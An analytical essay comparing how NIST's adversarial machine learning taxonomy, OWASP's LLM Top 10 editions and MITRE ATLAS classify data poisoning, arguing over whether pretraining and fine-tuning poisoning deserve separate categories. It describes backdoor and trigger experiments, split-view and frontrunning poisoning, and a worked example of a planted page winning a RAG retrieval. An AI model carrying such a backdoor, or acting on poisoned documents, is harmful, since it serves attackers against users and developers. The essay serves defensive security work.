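Companies deciding which attacks on their AI systems to prepare for usually start from a published list. Three of the best-known come from NIST, the standards agency; OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose rankings of common software flaws many developers follow; and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Each list has at least one category for poisoned training data, but none has separate categories for pretraining and fine-tuning. NIST and OWASP mention both stages, and OWASP adds a third, embedding, which mostly happens outside training.

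### The two editions from NIST

Vassilev and colleagues wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning* to give security specialists and machine-learning researchers a voluntary, shared vocabulary for attacks. Both editions (January 2024 and March 2025) classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of learning at which it happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The main stages are training and deployment, and Vassilev (2025) lists no others in the spring 2025 slides *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*. Data poisoning always happens in training, so classifying by stage separates it from prompt injection but does not show which part of training the attacker reached.

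The first edition comes closer to dividing the training stage. In it, Vassilev and colleagues describe the training of generative models as "two distinct stages", pretraining and fine-tuning. On pretraining, they discuss the scraping of public data, the purchase of expired domains, and a finding that an attacker can cause targeted failures by poisoning 0.001 percent of a web-scale dataset. They give fine-tuning one sentence, which says it "may also be susceptible" to poisoning.

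In the second edition, the matching paragraph no longer calls the stages distinct, and it drops the percentage and the sentence on fine-tuning. It now carries the identifier NISTAML.037, which covers training-time attacks as a single class. Its only remaining mention of fine-tuning is about the risk of model poisoning for companies that build on a model someone else trained or fine-tuned.

Dropping the 0.001 percent figure probably improved the second edition. That share of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would be about 39,000, while Souly and colleagues later needed only 250 poisoned documents for their gibberish backdoor at every model size they tested. Vassilev's slides on the second edition still give the old figure.

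The second edition broadens the official class, and its section on supply chains describes fine-tuning in more detail. The first edition covered poisoned data and poisoned models in one paragraph, mostly about datasets that are lists of web addresses. The second gives each its own subsection. The one on data adds that poisoning can affect instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may draw on large numbers of human participants. Its examples are a phrase that unlocks harmful answers and a trigger that ruins summaries. Both closely resemble the experiments of Rando and Tramèr and of Wan and colleagues.

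That subsection also describes such attacks as needing only a "relatively small portion" of the dataset. This is hard to check without knowing which stage it refers to. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5 percent of the comparisons to carry a backdoor into the chat model. In the largest pretraining experiment, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of the tokens.

The missing division leaves a gap in the recommended defences. Vassilev and colleagues recommend cryptographic hashes to detect changed web downloads, and filtering, though they warn that finding poison in a large corpus may be very difficult. Both defences are aimed at scraped data. They recommend nothing specific to hired writers or raters, although they have just named the stages that depend on these workers. The section could have included Rando and Tramèr's suggestion that one person write the prompt and another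 rank the answers.

### The pipeline diagram and the index

The NIST report separates the stages most clearly in a diagram, new in the second edition, of how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. The first of its four steps, pretraining, uses raw internet data, labelled "low quality/large quantity". The other three use small, high-quality sources, with ideal answers for supervised fine-tuning, human comparisons for reward modelling and human prompts for reinforcement learning.

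The diagram shows how developers train a model and doesn't include any attacks. Its labels still help defenders by distinguishing data that almost anyone can add to from data that few people write. Data labeled "high quality" can still be poisoned, since a poisoned answer can be fluent and correct in every other respect. The recipe is also out of date, since Olmo 3's supervised set was neither small nor mainly written by people, and its developers added a midtraining stage that the diagram lacks.

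The report's list of attacker capabilities does not separate the stages. Everyone who can insert or change training examples has the same capability, "training data control", whether they bought an expired domain or rank answers for a vendor. For predictive systems such as spam filters, Vassilev and colleagues also define a label limit, which applies when an attacker can supply examples but not their labels. The list for generative AI leaves it out, though it would describe several of the attackers in the published experiments quite well. The buyer of an expired domain can change a picture but not its caption, and the users behind the WildChat conversations wrote questions that other models answered.

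Vassilev explains in the slides that the identifiers in the second edition's index let people refer precisely to an attack and should help companies build products that check compliance. The index matters more than usual because these products can only record distinctions that have an identifier.

NIST's index lists "Training data attacks", the class that covers pretraining and fine-tuning of generative AI, only under privacy compromises, although the paragraph it points to is mainly about poisoning. The first edition's diagram of attacks already had a label with that name, so the class may have been carried over. Data poisoning has its own identifier, NISTAML.013, under both availability and integrity, but that identifier marks a passage about worm detectors and spam filters. The subsection on poisoning generative models has no identifier, and the index's supply-chain group contains only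 model poisoning.

"Fine-tuning circumvention" is the only class of attack in the taxonomy with fine-tuning in its name, and it has no identifier. In this attack, someone with control of a model, through its public weights or a company's fine-tuning service, trains away its refusals. The attacker chooses all the data and changes their own copy, so the class doesn't cover an outsider who slips examples into another developer's dataset.

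The report classifies poisoning mainly by the attacker's goal. For generative systems, the goals are to disrupt the service, make it give wrong or attacker-chosen output, extract private information, or enable misuse. These match the four attacks in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* almost exactly: gibberish, planted beliefs, prompt stealing and jailbreaking. Only jailbreaking failed in that study, although it works well in fine-tuning, and a defender who knows only the attacker's goal would miss that difference.

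### OWASP's single entry

OWASP's Top 10 for large language model applications is shorter and more practical than the NIST taxonomy. It is written mainly for people who build products with language models, many of whom will never pretrain one. Poisoning ranked third in the 2023–24 list, fourth in the 2025 list and fifth in the 2026 list.

The oldest of these, OWASP's *LLM03* ("Training Data Poisoning"), is a single entry covering the manipulation of pretraining data and of data used in fine-tuning or embedding. It states that these have "unique and sometimes shared attack vectors" but doesn't specify which are unique and which are shared. It clearly defines fine-tuning as adapting an existing model to a narrower purpose with a curated dataset. However, it states that pretraining data "refers to the process of training a model based on a task or dataset", which would fit fine-tuning just as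 well.

The entry gives split-view and frontrunning poisoning as examples for all three kinds of data, which is too broad. Both attacks depend on a developer collecting content from sites that outsiders can change, which is normal for pretraining but much rarer for a set of purchased answers. They could reach fine-tuning data in some cases, for instance if a developer fine-tuned an image model on captioned images downloaded from a list of web addresses.

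OWASP compares the stages only in a parenthesis that calls fine-tuning and embedding data "most common". It gives no figures and doesn't make clear whether attacks on such data are most common or the use of such data is. The second seems more likely to be true, since far more companies fine-tune models or connect them to documents than pretrain them.

OWASP's 2025 version, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, added tampered models, including model files that run harmful code when loaded. It defines each stage more clearly, in a single phrase, and names the stages because understanding them helps to locate where a weakness may have come from. It doesn't assign any of its five common vulnerabilities to a stage. Of its ten recommended measures, one advises developers to verify data during all stages, and only one names a particular stage, advising them to fine-tune models on specific datasets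 for different uses.

The further reading shows an emphasis on malicious models and model files, the subject of four of its eleven references. The others include a talk by Carlini on web-scale datasets and Wan and colleagues' paper on instruction tuning.

Split-view and frontrunning poisoning exploit the way developers collect data. Split-view poisoning relies on web addresses whose content can change, and frontrunning relies on snapshots with predictable timing. OWASP also mistakenly says in its 2025 entry that these attacks "exploit model training dynamics". Both are over before training begins, and they would work equally well on data collected for a search engine.

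The right remedy depends on whether the weakness lies in data collection or in training. If attackers alter files before a developer downloads them, hashes and delayed snapshots address the weakness, but adjusting the learning rate or watching the loss would not keep the altered files out. Some attacks do exploit training dynamics. Bouaziz and colleagues, for example, use texts that push a model's weights towards a secret that the texts never contain.

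*Development-time threats*, part of another OWASP project called the AI Exchange, correctly describes LAION-400M as a set of pointers to pictures that can change, and recommends checking each entry against its hash.

### Advice for whom?

Several of the ten measures in the 2025 entry suit only one stage, and readers have to work out which. Vetting data vendors applies to firms that sell written answers and ratings. Sandboxing a system to keep out unverified sources mostly means controlling crawlers and agents. Versioning a dataset to detect changes is practical for a fine-tuning set in a company's own storage, but for a web corpus it protects only the copy the developer has collected, which may already contain the poison.

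The experiments make monitoring the training loss look weaker. In *SilentCall*, the loss did not show which models had a working backdoor. Wan and colleagues had some success removing examples with large errors, but those examples carried wrong labels. Monitoring the loss might catch crude poisoning in a small labelled set, but there is little reason to expect it to catch a well-written backdoor.

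OWASP's 2025 entry also lists federated learning, in which many organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, as a technique for making models more robust. OWASP's AI Exchange, however, warns that federated learning increases the attack surface for poisoning because some participants may be malicious. Vassilev and colleagues likewise name it as a setting in which model poisoning is especially prevalent. The warning is better supported, since federated learning lets more parties influence the model while the coordinator sees less of their data.

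The AI Exchange separates the stages a little more than the Top 10 does. It advises companies to keep data in separate areas with different access rights, including one for training data from outside. For AI agents, it adds measures for the stages after pretraining: restricting who can edit human-feedback data and reward functions, keeping a version history, and assigning the writing, reviewing and deployment of changes to different people. These precautions make sense against a dishonest employee, but they don't protect against poisoned web pages, because the developer doesn't control who edits them. According to OWASP, attacks through biased fine-tuning otherwise follow the same routes as ordinary data and model poisoning.

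### The 2026 list

The current edition of OWASP's Top 10 security risks for LLM applications is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). OWASP says it based the updated rankings partly on thousands of real incidents and widened the cross-references to NIST, MITRE ATLAS and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. Prompt injection now ranks first, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth (SC Media, *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*).

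The 2026 edition still puts attacks on pretraining and fine-tuning in one entry. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security company Invicti, the poisoning entry "absorbs fine-tuning subversion". Weaknesses in retrieval stores, which hold the documents that an application searches, keep the separate entry they had in 2025.

Poisoning could have fallen from third to fifth without becoming less dangerous, because the ranking is relative. Excessive agency rose the most, which reflects the spread of agents that can take actions. Incident records also tend to miss hidden attacks such as backdoors.

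### What embedding poisoning means

OWASP's third kind of data is embedding data, but "embedding" can refer to several things. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The first layer of a language model holds such a list for every token and learns it in pretraining along with the other weights. The 2023–24 definition, in which embedding produces numbers "that can be used to train a language model", seems to describe this layer. If so, poisoning it is the same as poisoning pretraining.

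Most people who build applications would take "embedding" to mean using a separate model to turn each passage in a collection of documents, such as a company's policies, into numbers. When a user asks a question, the software embeds the question too, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds them to the chat model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An attacker who can add a document to the collection can influence the answers.

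Suppose each embedding is a list of only two numbers, and the software measures closeness by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A customer's question about refunds becomes (0.8, 0.6). The genuine refund policy, at (0.96, 0.28), scores 0.768 + 0.168 = 0.936. A planted page with a false policy, at (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. An unrelated holiday calendar, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0. If the software retrieves one passage, it picks the false policy, and the chat model will probably repeat it. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the software compares them in much the same way.

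Adding a million unrelated documents to the collection would not change the result, because none of them is close to the question. For much the same reason, clean training data fails to dilute poison that uses a rare trigger. A second genuine page about refunds might help if it scored above 0.96.

Unlike poisoned training data, however, the planted page doesn't change the chat model's weights, and removing it ends the attack at once. NIST therefore classifies the attack under deployment. In its taxonomy, the attack is indirect prompt injection, and an attacker who can alter documents that a model takes in while running has "resource control".

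OWASP's AI Exchange gives a reasonable argument for grouping the poisoning of document stores with the poisoning of training data. A company uses both to control what the model does, so the measures that protect one should protect the other. Access restrictions, records of where a document came from and checks for unexpected changes make sense for both. But a document store is easier to repair, because a developer can correct it without retraining the model. For this reason, the 2025 entry recommends keeping users' information in a searchable store instead of training on it. Following that advice moves the risk to a place where it is easier to undo, but it also gives anyone who can write to the store a much faster way to influence the answers.

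An attacker could also poison the data used to train the embedding model, so that it treats unrelated passages as similar. This is ordinary training-data poisoning aimed at a different and usually much smaller model.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, on ATT&CK, an older catalogue of computer intrusions. ATLAS groups attack methods, called techniques, by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at a given point, such as preparing resources or keeping access to a system. It lists poisoning training data, publishing a poisoned dataset and poisoning a retrieval store as separate techniques.

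The catalogue separates those techniques by where the attacker puts the material, not by stage of training. A poisoned dataset on a sharing site could end up in one developer's pretraining data and another's fine-tuning data without the attacker doing anything differently. This is sensible for a catalogue of attackers' behaviour, but it gives developers less help in deciding which of their own datasets to check first.

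ATLAS also records real incidents, and OWASP cites the ATLAS case on Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of poisoning. Tay's conversations with the public would be hard to classify as either pretraining data or a curated fine-tuning set.

| List | Category for poisoned training data | Treatment of pretraining and fine-tuning | Poisoned retrieval documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, first edition (January 2024) | Poisoning attacks, with data and models together | "Two distinct stages" in the text, but no separate classes | Indirect prompt injection |
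| NIST, second edition (March 2025) | Data poisoning, divided mainly by the attacker's goal | Four steps in a diagram; one class of training-time attacks | Indirect prompt injection |
| OWASP Top 10, 2023–24 | Third: training data poisoning | Both named and defined in one entry | Same entry, under embedding |
| OWASP Top 10, 2025 | Fourth: data and model poisoning | Both named in one entry | Same entry, plus a separate one (eighth) |
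| OWASP Top 10, 2026 | Fifth: data and model poisoning | One entry, which also takes in fine-tuning subversion | Separate entry (ninth) |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Data poisoning, among the development-time threats | Same routes, with extra controls for human feedback and rewards | Same controls as training data |
| MITRE ATLAS | Separate techniques for training data and published datasets | Not a dimension | Separate technique |

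### Reasons to name the stages

The best reason to classify poisoning by stage is that different organisations may run each stage. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in generative AI one group may collect the data, another train the model and a third build the application. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on 10,000 patient notes can find out who wrote the notes, read many of them, limit who may edit them and retrain within days if it finds a problem. It can do none of this for the trillions of tokens used to train the base model, but it can test the model for planted behaviour, choose a developer that documents its data and build the application on the assumption that the model may misbehave. A single entry on poisoning gives the hospital one checklist that mixes steps it can take with steps meant for someone else.

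Pretraining and fine-tuning data also call for different kinds of trust. In the second edition's discussion of scale, Vassilev and colleagues point out that usually no single organisation controls all the data behind a large model, which undermines the traditional idea of a protected corporate perimeter. They say this is partly because some datasets are lists of links. That describes image collections better than text, since Common Crawl distributes the saved pages themselves. Their larger point still holds for text, because the pages come from perhaps millions of owners. By contrast, about twenty parties could have altered Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set, few enough that a developer could list them, question them and sign contracts with them.

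Remedies differ for the same reason. Those for a crawl target pages, for example by removing comments, while those for a fine-tuning set target people, for example by checking access logs and counting each person's examples. Provenance records, which NIST and OWASP both recommend, are much more useful for a fine-tuning set. A record that a paragraph came from a particular web address on a particular day can be accurate but is weak evidence that the paragraph is clean, because the poison may already have been there when the crawler arrived.

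Shared labels may also make testing look more complete than it is. If a supplier reports that it tested a model against data poisoning and cites one identifier, the buyer can't tell whether the supplier examined the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data or neither. Separate identifiers would at least show which stage the report leaves out. This will have practical consequences if industry builds compliance tools on the index, as Vassilev hopes.

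### Reasons to keep one category

Poisoning in pretraining and poisoning in fine-tuning are alike in important ways. Researchers have planted backdoors at both stages that activate only when a trigger appears. At both, the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share of the data, so a tiny percentage is not reassuring. Separate entries for the two stages would repeat much of the explanation, and some readers might conclude that a risk listed under the other stage did not apply to them.

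The boundary between the stages is also blurred, and developers keep moving it. Olmo 3's midtraining already included some instruction data, and Boisvert and colleagues showed that a web page can poison fine-tuning through records of an agent's browsing. The reasons for using two categories instead of one could also justify six, for pretraining, midtraining, long-document training, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. That list would need revising whenever a laboratory changed its training recipe.

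Suppose a deployed agent runs an attacker's command whenever it sees a certain phrase. Someone investigating the incident can observe the trigger and the harm, and may be able to study the weights, but usually can't tell whether the behaviour came from a crawled page, a contractor's example or a tampered download. The investigator can therefore immediately classify the attack by goal, as NIST does, but can't classify it by stage until someone has searched the training data, which in most cases only the developer can do.

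The Top 10's length is also a reason to keep poisoning as one entry, since a second would push out another risk and the combined entry ranked only fifth in OWASP's own data. But that has little bearing on whether the stages differ, and a single entry can cover them in two short parts.

The two sets of arguments apply to different tasks. Someone deciding what to protect needs to consider organisations, access and remedies, whereas the shared mechanism and the difficulty of attribution matter when describing an attack that has already worked. NIST's taxonomy could support both tasks with little change, because it already treats stage as a dimension separate from the attacker's goal. It would only need stage values beyond training and deployment, including "unknown".

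Recording who could write the data would probably be even more useful. The current labels use "training data control" for a visitor's comment, a chatbot user's question, a page that an agent happened to open, and data written by a vendor's employee or the maintainer of a public dataset. The first three are text from strangers, though they may enter at different stages, while the employee and the maintainer are known people whose access can be revoked.
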